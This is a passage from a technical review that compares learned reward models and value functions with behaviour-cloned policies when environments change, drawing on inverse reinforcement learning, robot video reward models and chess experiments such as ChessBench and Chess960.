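When the physics changed, rewards that depended only on the state worked better than rewards that also depended on actions. In small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, the state-only reward matched the true one and trained an optimal policy under new transitions. The reward that also depended on actions trained a policy only slightly better than random. In a maze, the researchers moved a wall so that the agent had to pass it on the right instead of the left. Only the state-only AIRL reward consistently trained new policies to reach the goal. Rewards that depended on actions led the agent back to its old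 path, which the wall now blocked.

The harder test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of its front legs, so it needed a different gait. With a policy trained on the state-only AIRL reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, scoring 130.3. The GAIL imitation policy, which had been near-optimal on the healthy ant, scored −58.8 and failed to move the disabled ant forward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 315.5, so the AIRL-trained policy reached about 41% of that score.

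As with the robot arm, the policies using learned rewards were trained in the new setting and the old policy was not. That extra training alone does not explain the result, though. Policies trained with the disabled legs on rewards from GAN-GCL, a version of guided cost learning that evaluates whole runs, scored only about −44. In the maze, GAN-GCL policies scored −40.2 and −41.8, worse than the −29.9 of the GAIL policy, which had no training in the new setting. However, GAN-GCL had already performed poorly on the original tasks, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of changing the physics.

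Other researchers have had mixed success with these tests. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused the tasks and reported that its learned reward helped to retrain a policy. *f-IRL* (2020) could not match AIRL's reported performance on the disabled ant and quoted the original figures instead. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repeated the maze and ant tests and added an ant with legs twice as long. It found that transfer depends on which algorithm trains the policy while AIRL learns the reward. In a maze test, rewards learned with PPO transferred well, while those learned with soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, did poorly. The paper recommends learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with soft actor-critic. A state-only reward removes one cause of failure, but the training procedure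 can still make it transfer poorly.

### Rewards that fail before anything changes

The EvIL experiments show how serious this second problem is. Sapora and colleagues gave the standard method 100 expert runs and a reward network that took only states as input. Policies trained on the resulting rewards still performed far worse than the expert in the original environment. The simulated ant ended with a negative return, and the simulated Hopper, Walker and Humanoid robots stopped improving well below the expert's level. A researcher who started a transfer test from such a reward would mistake its existing fault for an effect of the new physics.

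The cause appears to be how poorly the standard method's reward tracked the true reward. On states that the learner visited, their correlation was just 0.14, even with five learners and five reward networks. The repaired method reached 0.67. Occasionally restarting the policy during training, without any of the other repairs, raised the standard method's correlation to 0.63, while using a larger reward network instead lowered it to −0.02. Restarts probably help because they expose the reward network to unskilled policies again, and a new policy in a new body also starts out unskilled.

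EvIL also uses shaping to speed up retraining. An evolutionary search tries 64 candidate versions of Φ in each of 300 generations and favours those that help a new policy learn fastest. Because Φ depends only on states, it should not change which policy is best, even under new physics.

Sapora and colleagues then changed the environment in two ways. In one test, the robot took a random action 5% of the time. In the other, they varied limb lengths and joint ranges to make ten variants of each robot. EvIL did best in both tests, followed by the repaired reward without shaping, and then by behaviour cloning. Cloning's performance dropped markedly when the limbs changed. However, the cloned policy was not trained in the new bodies, and Sapora and colleagues partly credit interactive training for the difference. The random actions also test drift more than a change in what each action does, since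 they mainly push the robot into states that the demonstrations lack.

### Two experts under different physics

If researchers cannot assume that the goal depends only on states, they can also collect demonstrations under different physics. In the corridor, a second expert with swapped buttons presses left. A reward for pressing right fits only the first expert, while a reward for being in cell 5 fits both.

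Earlier theory gave a yes-or-no condition under which two experts determine the reward up to a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this condition is not enough when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. In their counterexample, the expert is rewarded for being in one of two states. In the first environment, actions don't affect the next state, so the expert acts at random, and a reversed reward, with the opposite sign, explains this equally well. In the second environment, one action has a tiny effect, which satisfies the condition, but the reversed reward still fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on the reversed reward performs very poorly under the expert's reward.

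Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure *how* different the two environments are. Each one has its own family of shaping changes that its expert cannot reveal. The researchers calculate an angle θ between the two families, leaving aside the constant shifts that all environments share. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any new environment

loss ≤ ε / (η·σ·sin²(θ/2))

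where η and σ are constants of the problem. Reducing the angle from 90° to 10° makes this bound about 66 times larger, so two nearly identical environments offer little protection.

With a single expert, the bound becomes

loss ≤ (2/η) · max(2ε/σ, D²·sin²φ)

where φ is the largest angle between the old and new physics, and D is the greatest distance between two candidate rewards. More demonstrations can reduce the first term in the brackets but not the second. For an unrestricted reward learned from one expert, the guarantee is therefore useful only for small changes in physics.

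These bounds identify what helps transfer but are too loose to certify a robot. For the usual model of a partly random expert, the two-expert bound contains the factor exp(2R/(τ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest reward and τ sets how random the expert is. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, this factor alone is about 485 million. The theory also assumes that the learner knows how far ahead the expert plans, which is set by the discount factor γ. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have different discount factors in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward that fits the experts' behavior, or exactly one that fits perfectly but is wrong.

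In a 6 × 6 grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards from two experts, one in a north wind and one in an east wind. They tested the rewards in a south wind and in a grid with rotated actions, where "right" moved the agent down. The rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the two training environments more different, especially to the grid with rotated actions. But the method needed a lot of data. The experiments used between a thousand and a million expert runs for a grid of 36 cells. They did not include a cloned policy for comparison.

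### One training environment or several

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tested policies and rewards under 1,000 unseen sets of transition rules in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Every method received 100 expert runs. The learned rewards could depend on actions, so they lacked AIRL's protection. The table gives the loss in the worst unseen environment, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). Each training set contained ten environments, which either differed from each other to a similar degree or formed an uneven mixture.

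| Method | Training environments used | Loss, evenly different set | Loss, uneven set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Learned reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Robust imitation policy (RIME) | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Learned reward, environments in rotation | all ten | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learned reward, environments chosen by the learner | chosen from ten | 2.86 | 12.63 |

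With one training environment, the cloned policy beat the learned reward on both sets. The learned reward was used to compute an exact new policy for each test environment, while the cloned policy stayed fixed, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in poor optimisation. When the training environments were equivalent for learning the reward, all methods performed similarly on them.

On the evenly different set, demonstrations from varied environments cut the learned reward's loss from 18.18 to 3.15 and the imitation policy's from 15.05 to 4.91. On the uneven set, rotating through the environments left the learned reward barely ahead of a policy cloned from one of them. Letting the learner choose where to watch the expert produced the clear gain. In a separate test with 100 mazes, that method needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. It often chose mazes in which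 the expert could not reach any goal. When the expert wanders at random in such a maze, the learner can infer that no reachable cell is better than another.

The environments are tiny, and a real robot would also have to learn its new physics from experience. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a second source of error, alongside errors in the reward. Even so, the results match the theory closely. A reward learned from one environment has no general advantage over a policy when the effects of actions change. It does have an advantage if the demonstrations cover sufficiently different physics, or if the designer knows that the goal depends only on states and builds the reward model accordingly. The disabled ant experiment supports the second route, but even a correctly designed reward model needs a training method that produces rewards a new policy can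 learn from.

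## Robot reward models that judge video of unfamiliar tasks

A reward model that has learned only one goal, such as running forwards, can't judge how well a robot folds a towel. Researchers have therefore built reward models that take camera images of a robot and a written instruction, and score how well the robot is carrying out the instruction. In principle, such a model can score a task that nobody has demonstrated to it, since a new sentence is enough to specify the task. Many cloned policies now take camera images as input too, so an unfamiliar object or camera angle can mislead both the reward model and the policy.

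### How sharply a cloned policy can fail

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, tested a cloned policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It was a *diffusion policy*, a network that starts from random numbers and refines them into a movement over several steps. During training, the cup was the only object on the table. The researchers then ran the policy 50 times in each of two changed scenes. One had no second red object, and they expected that change to be harmless. The policy succeeded 38 times there, but only 4 times when another red object was in view. The arm still tended to move towards the red cup but often failed to grasp it.

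The second red object thus reduced the policy's successes by about nine-tenths. Vincent and colleagues give no success rate for the original table, so retention in the usual sense is unknown. Their simulations also show that it is hard to predict which changes do harm. Recolouring a can and the floor badly hurt one policy, and recolouring a square part badly hurt another, but two other policies handled recoloured objects well.

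### Scoring progress from a video

Most video reward models get their training labels from the clock. In a successful demonstration, the robot is presumably about halfway through the task when the video is halfway through. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a model R to output t/T at frame t of a video with T frames. If the video shows a different task from the one in the instruction, the model should output zero:

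loss = Σ (R(frames 1 to t, instruction) − t/T)² + Σ R(frames 1 to t of another video, instruction)²

For a ten-frame video of a robot picking up a cup, the target at frame 6 is 0.6. If the same video is paired with an instruction to close a drawer, the target is 0 at every frame.

A model trained only on successful videos may learn that scores always go up. It may then reward failures, which are most of what it will see during practice. Zhang and colleagues create artificial failures by playing part of a video backwards. The cup video might run forwards to frame 6 and then return to frames 5 and 4, as if the robot had reached for the cup and lost it. The targets for these last three frames are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The researchers also mark only the first frame's position, because a model given every frame's number could predict progress by counting.

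For the simulated tests, the training data included five demonstrations of each of 20 simulated tabletop tasks from Meta-World. Zhang and colleagues added about 356,000 recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection covering many robots, and used a language model to reword the Meta-World instructions. They kept the pretrained image and text encoders fixed and trained only a small network on top of them.

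The first test used successful videos of 17 unseen tasks that looked similar to the training tasks but needed new motions, such as closing a door instead of opening it. The rank correlation between score and time, which is 1 if the score always rises, was 0.79, compared with 1.00 on the training tasks. In the second test, the model had to rank failed, nearly successful and successful attempts. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.82 with the correct one, but only 0.56 when the model was trained without rewound videos.

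The model could follow successful attempts and still struggle to recognise failed ones. When it was trained without the Meta-World demonstrations, on only the public recordings, it still scored 0.77 on successful videos of unseen tasks, but its score for ordering good and bad attempts fell to 0.18. Telling the model every frame's number caused a smaller drop in the ordering score, to 0.71, and raised the score on successful videos to 0.85.

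### What practice adds

The robot learns a new task by practising it with reinforcement learning, while the reward model scores each moment. In ReWiND, the robot also gets a bonus reward when a human supervisor signals that an attempt has succeeded.

On eight unseen Meta-World tasks, the starting policy almost always failed. After 100,000 steps of practice with the ReWiND reward, its success rate reached 79%, averaged over the middle half of the results. Practice with only the success bonus left the rate near zero, so the learned reward was essential. VLC, an earlier video reward model, reached about 40%, although it had ranked good and bad attempts slightly worse than chance. A reward model can therefore provide some useful guidance even if it evaluates failed attempts poorly.

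In the real-world test, a two-armed robot attempted five tasks. An hour of practice raised average success from 12% to 68% with ReWiND, and from 8% to 10% with VLC. Two of the tasks, separating cups and folding a towel, counted as familiar, so these averages do not measure success in unfamiliar conditions alone. The other three involved a cluttered scene, a new spatial arrangement or new wording. ReWiND did not help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. The reward model also gave poor scores to a successful demonstration in which the robot passed a sponge from one arm to the other and scrubbed a plate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the public recordings lacked two-armed robots and the sponge was partly hidden.

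Kim, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, label video by task step instead of by time. Their system, REDS, learns to recognize the step and gives a higher reward for later steps. After training on opening a door and on opening and closing a drawer, REDS guided new policies to close a door and a window. Those policies did about as well as, or better than, policies guided by a version of REDS trained on the target task. The reward also remained useful when the lighting and table position changed, and when a different make of robot arm did the task. In a real furniture-assembly task, 150 practice attempts with REDS raised the average number of completed steps from 1.10 to 2.45. Training with two other rewards brought the average to only 1.25 and 1.10.

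These experiments show that a learned reward model can guide practice on tasks it was not trained on. Neither paper tested a cloned policy under the same changes, so the results do not show that one would have lost more performance. Zhang and colleagues trained even ReWiND's starting policy by *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from recorded actions with rewards attached, rather than by cloning. Kim and colleagues used the same method for furniture assembly.

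### Twenty-two judges and one imitator

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate such judges are on 2,831 attempts by 14 types of robot. Each judge was a *vision-language model*, which takes images and text as input and produces text. It scored video of each whole attempt from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). People checked every reference score, and the error is the average distance between the model's score and the reference. For comparison, if all five reference scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2.

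The researchers trained two of the 22 models for this job, on 45,072 scored examples that shared no task descriptions with the test. The larger one, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest error, 0.665, and the worst model had 1.607. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had 0.691, the larger GPT-5 had 0.811, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model specialised for robotics, had 0.906. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so the ranking is out of date.

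Errors varied widely between settings. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on recordings from one laboratory and 1.37 on those from another. RoboReward 8B, the best model overall, had an error of 1.39 on one two-armed robot. A judge's average error is therefore not a reliable guide to its error in a new laboratory.

Much of the accuracy of the purpose-built judges came from examples of failure. The Open X-Embodiment recordings show successful demonstrations, so Lee and colleagues created failures by cutting videos short and by changing a video's instruction so that the robot had done only part of the task or none of it. They also had real failures from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests on a single robot platform. The table shows the errors of the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model.

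| Training | All settings | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| No training for this job | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes, plus RoboArena's real failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus artificial failures | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without the artificial failures improved the model on RoboArena but made it much worse overall. It had learned to recognise failure on the platform where it had seen real failures, but not on other robots.

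Lee and colleagues then used the judges to train a real robot arm. They started with a diffusion policy trained on BridgeData V2, a set of demonstrations for this type of arm. The policy had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and open a drawer, in settings absent from its training data. Each success rate in the next table comes from 20 runs, so one run changes the rate by 5 percentage points.

| Reward during practice | Toy monkey | Drawer |
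|---|---|---|
| None (imitation policy without practice) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judging success | 75% | 90% |

This experiment is the section's closest to a fair comparison of judge and imitator, because the policy and RoboReward 8B had both learned from recordings of this type of arm and both faced an unfamiliar setting. Practice with a human judge's scores shows how much the policy can gain when the scores are right. Practice with RoboReward 8B's scores produced 64% of that gain for the monkey and 88% for the drawer, compared with 7% and 44% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. RoboReward 8B's scores were still good enough to learn from in both settings, where the imitation policy was nearly useless.

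However, Lee and colleagues report no success rates for the same tasks in familiar settings, so the table doesn't show how far each side's performance fell after the change. The judge also started from a model trained on a vast amount of internet data, which may have helped it more than any advantage of judging over acting. With a weaker judge, most of the practice was wasted. This fits the simulated results, where a judge's accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies it trained.

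### When the camera moves or the box changes

Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, kept the task the same and changed how it looked. Their reward model, FLORA, needs five demonstrations. It tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target in three dimensions instead of scoring images directly. A language model writes a short program that calculates progress from these points, and an optimiser sets the program's numbers.

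They compared FLORA with several video reward models, including a version of ReWiND that they trained on both public recordings and demonstrations of the task. In eight simulated tasks, they moved the objects and the gripper by 40 centimetres, turned the camera by 30 degrees, or changed the objects' colour and size. The table gives two measures for each reward model. *Ranking* is the correlation between the model's ordering of good and bad attempts and the simulator's. *Gap* is the average difference between the model's scores for successful and failed attempts.

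| | Training setting | New positions | New viewpoint | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, ranking | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| FLORA, ranking | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| ReWiND, gap | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| FLORA, gap | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

ReWiND was about as robust as FLORA at ranking, retaining 75% to 85% of its ranking score compared with 66% to 84% for FLORA. But the gap between ReWiND's scores for success and failure shrank by at least three-quarters. A learner gets little guidance when success and failure score almost the same, even if success usually scores slightly higher.

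Xu and colleagues tested the reward models on a real robot arm that had to open a hinged box. They kept each model unchanged and let the arm practise for 30 minutes in each of five altered settings: two with the box moved, one with the camera turned by nearly 45 degrees, and two with new boxes. The arm then opened the box in 89 of 100 runs with FLORA and 12 of 100 with ReWiND. Ten of ReWiND's successes came from the smallest change, which moved the box 5 centimetres in each direction. When the shift was 10 centimetres, ReWiND had no successes in 20 runs.

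In the original setting, the arm succeeded in 8 of 20 runs after 20 minutes of practice with ReWiND and in all 20 after 40 minutes. Some of the failures after 30 minutes in the new settings may therefore reflect slow learning, and more time might have helped. Still, a reward model that had taught the arm to succeed in every run became almost useless after changes that a person would barely notice. Practising in each new setting did not make up for the bad scores, just as practice did not make up for the weaker of the two learned rewards in the simulated reaching test.

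Xu and colleagues did not test a cloned policy, so their results can't show whether the reward model or the policy degrades faster. They do show that reward models aren't always robust to visual change. FLORA's advantage comes partly from its designers, who decided that relative positions matter rather than pixels. The state-only reward for the disabled ant is similar, since restricting the model's inputs protected it from a particular change.

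Xu and colleagues replaced FLORA's program with a neural network that received the same tracked points. The network followed successful demonstrations almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, but in the original setting it scored 0.60 at ranking good and bad attempts, compared with 0.80 for the program. With new positions, the network scored 0.52 and the program 0.57, so the network's score fell less but was still slightly lower.

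### Failed attempts are unfamiliar too

Even if the room, robot and task stay the same, a reward model trained on demonstrations can encounter unfamiliar situations, because it has to score a robot that is still learning and makes mistakes no demonstrator would make. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in Meta-World and in LIBERO, another set of simulated household tasks.

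One of the judges tested was Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that predicts progress. After further training on LIBERO, it scored 0.98 for tracking progress towards completion and 0.61 for tracking movement away from it, on a scale where 1 is best. In Meta-World the two figures were 0.77 and 0.15. In one example, Robometer kept giving high scores after an attempt to put a bowl on a plate had gone wrong. A lack of failures in training can't fully explain this, because Robometer's original training included comparisons with poor and failed attempts.

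Wu and colleagues' alternative, eVTA₀, learns from a robot's own successful and failed attempts, with no labels except the final outcome. At each moment, the model predicts the probability p of eventual success, and training pulls that prediction towards the model's prediction one step later. At the last step, the target is the actual outcome, 1 or 0. Over many updates, information about the outcome spreads back to earlier moments. If a robot usually succeeds once it has a firm grip on the bowl, training first raises the prediction at the grip, then at the movements that lead to it.

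Strictly speaking, eVTA₀ is a value function, because the probability of success it estimates depends on which policy is acting. The researchers subtract 1 from this probability to get a reward, so a 30% chance of success gives −0.7 per step and near-certain success gives almost 0. They also measured how well the scores separate successful from failed attempts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. eVTA₀ reached 0.98 on LIBERO and 0.94 on Meta-World, while Robometer reached 0.85 and 0.65 after further training on each benchmark.

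To see how this affects learning, Wu and colleagues started with a general-purpose robot policy that had already learned the LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. It then practised for 6,400 attempts with different rewards. On the longest tasks, practice with eVTA₀ raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points, and a hand-written reward raised it by 2.2 points. A reward for success alone lowered it by 1.4 points, and Robometer lowered it by 13.8 points. The imitation policy would have done better on these familiar tasks without Robometer's rewards.

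In tests on real robots, Wu and colleagues let the policy practise with eVTA₀ and regularly retrained eVTA₀ on the policy's latest attempts. Under changed conditions, where the original imitation policy had the most trouble, success rose 35 to 36 points above that policy's level, compared with 20 to 26 points over all conditions. With a fixed eVTA₀ and the same amount of data, success under changed conditions was 15 to 20 points lower, so roughly half of the gain there depended on the retraining.

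This experiment tests an imitation policy and a judge-trained policy under the same change, but the judge-trained policy had extra practice and the judge had new data. The result supports a system that keeps learning, and is weaker evidence of how well a judge extrapolates from its initial training.

### Using the judge as an alarm

Inaccurate scores do less damage if the robot doesn't learn from them directly. In *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), a cloned policy controls the robot while Robometer estimates progress. If the estimate drops sharply over 75 steps, or fails to rise over 225, a person takes over and finishes the task. The policy then trains on these corrections by imitation, as in the original DAgger method. A false alarm wastes some of the person's time but doesn't teach the robot anything wrong.

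On each of four LIBERO tasks, the best alarm setting reached at least 96% balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it left alone. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' finding that Robometer's scores on LIBERO had almost no relation to progress or outcome unless they first trained it further on those tasks. Li and colleagues tuned their alarm thresholds on recorded attempts, but tuning can't make uninformative scores predict failure. The two groups may have fed the videos to the model differently.

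Li and colleagues also tried the alarm on four real tasks, without changing its settings. Three resembled examples in Robometer's training data, but the fourth, taking a towel and a screwdriver out of a basket, did not. On that task, two rounds of corrections using the alarm raised the policy's unaided success from 75% to 90%. With each of two rival alarms, the policy reached 80%, which is two fewer successes in 20 runs.

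## Chess: predicting who is winning against predicting the best move

Few of the experiments with video judges also tested a cloned policy, and any that did used different networks and training data for the judge and the policy. Chess allows a more closely matched comparison, because a chess engine can label any position with both its best move and the chance of winning. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) used such labels to train the same kind of network on three different targets. The judge in this comparison is a value function, not a reward model, because it predicts the result of an unfinished game.

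### Three targets from one engine

The labels come from Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that looks many moves ahead. Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games played by people on the website Lichess. For each position, Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the probability that the side to move would win (the *state value*). It also spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion *action values*. The best-move label is the move with the highest action value. The researchers published the dataset as ChessBench.

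Stockfish takes about 1.5 seconds to label the best move in a position, thirty times as long as it takes to label the state value, because it evaluates each of the roughly 30 legal moves. So if the cloned policy does worse than the state-value player, the reason is not that Stockfish spent less time on the policy's labels.

The network is a transformer that reads the position as a string of characters. For the two value targets, the researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 bins, each about 0.8 points wide, and trained the network to predict the right bin. They also spread each label over neighbouring bins, so that predicting 61% for a position worth 62% is penalised less than predicting 20%. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) recommends this technique for value functions in general. For behaviour cloning, the network assigns a probability to each of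 the 1,968 moves that the notation can express and is trained with the ordinary cloning loss.

Each network is then used to choose moves in a different way. The cloned policy runs once on the position and plays its most probable move. The action-value player runs its network on the position paired with each legal move, and plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. The state-value player runs its network on the board that each legal move would produce. Because it would then be the opponent's turn, the network predicts the opponent's chance of winning, so the player picks the move with the lowest value.

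Both value players therefore examine every legal move before choosing. Monroe and Chalmers (*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, 2024) describe this as emulating a search one move deep, and estimate that it takes about twenty times as much computation as a policy with the same network. As in best-of-n, the method that uses a judge gets more computation per decision.

### The value players win, by a margin that depends on the data

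Chess players compare strength by Elo rating. A lead of d points predicts an average score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 250 points means a score of about 81%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so again only differences have a meaning.

The table shows the results for networks with 9 million parameters. The first three columns of results use labels from a million games. For the last column, Ruoss and colleagues gave each network exactly 40 million labels.

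| Training target | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's move chosen | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action value | 83.3% | 63.0% | +492 | +252 |
| State value | 77.5% | 58.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Best move (cloning) | 65.7% | 56.7% | 0 | 0 |

A million games yield 1.6 billion action values but only about 55 million state values or best moves. When the players are trained on equal numbers of labels, the action-value player's lead over the state-value player disappears, so that lead probably came from the extra data. The cloned policy is still about 250 points behind both.

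The state-value player leads the cloned policy by 1.8 points on ordinary positions and by 11.8 points on puzzles, which might mean that cloning suffers more on unfamiliar positions. Puzzles come from real games but are unusual, typically with a single good move. Only 1.3% of them also appear in the full ChessBench training set, compared with 14.7% of ordinary test positions.

Part of that difference arises because a player must find every move of a puzzle's solution. If each solution had two independent moves, the puzzle scores would correspond to 88% and 81% per move, a gap of 7 points. Another part probably comes from the ordinary positions, where several moves may be equally good, so a player can often disagree with Stockfish without making a mistake. The 1.8-point gap there may therefore understate the value player's advantage. The tournament supports this, because the cloned policy lost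 heavily in whole games, which consist largely of ordinary positions.

Puzzle scores are also a poor guide to playing strength. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained a strong chess policy further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 260 points.

### What a best-move label leaves out

Suppose White has three moves, which Stockfish scores at 62%, 61% and 8%. A best-move label marks the first as correct and treats the other two as equally wrong. The three action values also show that the second move is nearly as good and that the third is a blunder. Even the state value of 62% shows that White is slightly better, which the best-move label does not. When several moves tie for best, Ruoss and colleagues pick one arbitrarily as the label, so the cloned policy also has to fit some arbitrary choices.

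A choice among 30 moves can carry at most log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits of information, and a choice among 128 bins at most 7. The true amounts are smaller because some moves and values are much more common than others. Together, all 30 action values for a position could carry up to 210 bits.

Ruoss and colleagues attribute the weakness of cloning mainly to this loss of information. They suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves, rather than only its first choice, would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

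Some indirect evidence comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game program, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same principles. Their networks have one output for moves and another for the expected result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela's move output learns to match the share of visits each move received in a search of many continuations, while the value output learns from the final result of the game. The move output is therefore a cloned policy with the richer kind of label that Ruoss and colleagues had in mind. Researchers can use either output to choose moves without further search. The last two rows of the table show versions of Chessformer, a transformer designed for Leela. The version in the final row and the convolutional network come from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026).

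| Network | Tested by | Policy player | Value player | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Ruoss and colleagues | 1777 | 1992 | 215 |
| Leela T82 | Ruoss and colleagues | 2292 | 2418 | 126 |
| Leela, convolutional | Monroe and colleagues | 2096 | 2168 | 72 |
| Chessformer, 2024 | Monroe and Chalmers | 2347 | 2385 | 38 |
| Chessformer, 2026 | Monroe and colleagues | 2374 | 2466 | 92 |

All five gaps are smaller than the 264 points between the state-value player and the cloned policy, and four are less than half that size. This fits the guess, but AlphaZero's gap of 215 points shows that richer move labels are not enough by themselves. The gap may have shrunk partly because the value players in this comparison learned from final results (win, draw or loss), which are much noisier labels than Stockfish's estimates of positions.

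Miłosz and colleagues give two reasons why a policy that imitates a search may be weaker than it could be. The search's visit counts only roughly indicate which move works best for a player that cannot search afterwards, and such a player also drifts into positions that the training games lack. To remove both problems, they trained the 2026 Chessformer policy further by having it play against itself without search. After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained only about 17 points.

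Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) reran the three-way comparison with less data in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* and got a different order. They trained networks of similar size on 100,000 games. The cloned policy reached 1467 Elo and the state-value player 1078, each with about 6.6 million labels. The action-value player reached 1521 with 193 million labels. The cloned policy also did better than the state-value player on puzzles (20.8% against 17.4%).

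This is probably because a state-value player has to compare boards that differ by a single move. If its estimates are off by ten percentage points, it can't distinguish a move worth 62% from one worth 55%, even if it can tell a won game from a lost one. The information in value labels may therefore help only once the network has enough data to make fine distinctions. Ruoss and colleagues also had accurate labels from an engine, whereas a learner that estimates values from recorded play, as in many video games, has a harder task.

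### Shuffled pieces

*Chess960*, also called Fischer random chess, starts with the pieces behind the pawns in one of 960 arrangements, the same for both sides. The rules are otherwise unchanged, apart from adjusted castling, but memorised openings lose most of their use. Ruoss and colleagues had their 9-million-parameter action-value player, trained on the full ChessBench, play other programs on Lichess. It was rated 2054 in standard chess and 1539 in Chess960. Taken at face value, the 515-point drop means that the player would score 5% against an opponent it had previously equalled.

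Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter policy by behavior cloning on ChessBench's best-move labels and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. In standard chess, it scored 61% and finished third of six, with a relative Elo of +88. In Chess960, it scored 36% and finished fifth, with a relative Elo of −110.

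These ratings average zero within each tournament, so when the policy's rating falls, the average rating of the Stockfish versions rises. The policy's rating fell by 198 points, but it fell by about 237 points relative to the average of the five Stockfish versions. The policy also didn't play the most unfamiliar phase of the Chess960 games, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides.

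On Lichess, the same policy seemed to play no worse in Chess960, where its rating was 1571, than in standard chess, where it was 1550. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and patterns, so they play worse in Chess960 too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games. The policy played humans in 57% of its Chess960 games and 14% of its standard games.

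The details of those games make the stable rating hard to interpret. In Chess960, the policy lost 63% of its games, up from 35% in standard chess, but its opponents' average rating also rose, from 1572 to 2041. By the Elo formula, its results in standard chess correspond to a rating of about 1530, close to the published one, while its results in Chess960 correspond to about 1890, more than 300 points above the published one. A mixture of very strong and very weak opponents could cause this mismatch. With only 100 games in each variant, the Lichess ratings are weak evidence that the policy kept its strength.

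### Why the drops cannot be subtracted

It is tempting to set the value player's loss of 515 points against the cloned policy's loss of 198, or its apparent gain of 21, and conclude that the judge degrades faster. The conditions differ too much for that:

| | Value player on Lichess | Cloned policy against Stockfish | Cloned policy on Lichess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 9 million | 270 million | 270 million |
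| Opponents | almost all programs | five weakened Stockfish versions | people and programs |
| Who plays the Chess960 opening | the value player | Stockfish, for ten moves | the cloned policy |
| Rating in standard chess | 2054 | +88 | 1550 |
| Rating in Chess960 | 1539 | −110 | 1571 |

The choice of opponents alone can change a rating by more than any of these drops. Ruoss and colleagues' largest value player had a Lichess rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against programs, a difference of 596 points. Lichess also rates Chess960 separately from standard chess, so even the ratings of 2054 and 1539 are not on the same scale.

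A larger network might also have coped better with shuffled pieces, whatever its training target. Ruoss and colleagues let their players choose only legal moves and used a separate check to keep them from unknowingly repeating a position for the third time, which leads to a draw. The cloned policy of Mészáros and colleagues had neither form of help. It drew 41% of its standard games on Lichess, and they name such repetitions as a common cause.

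Neither group tested both kinds of player on Chess960. A fair test would pit Ruoss and colleagues' three networks, which are the same size and were trained on equal numbers of labels, against the same Stockfish versions in standard chess and Chess960. This would need no new training data.

### Legal moves on impossible boards

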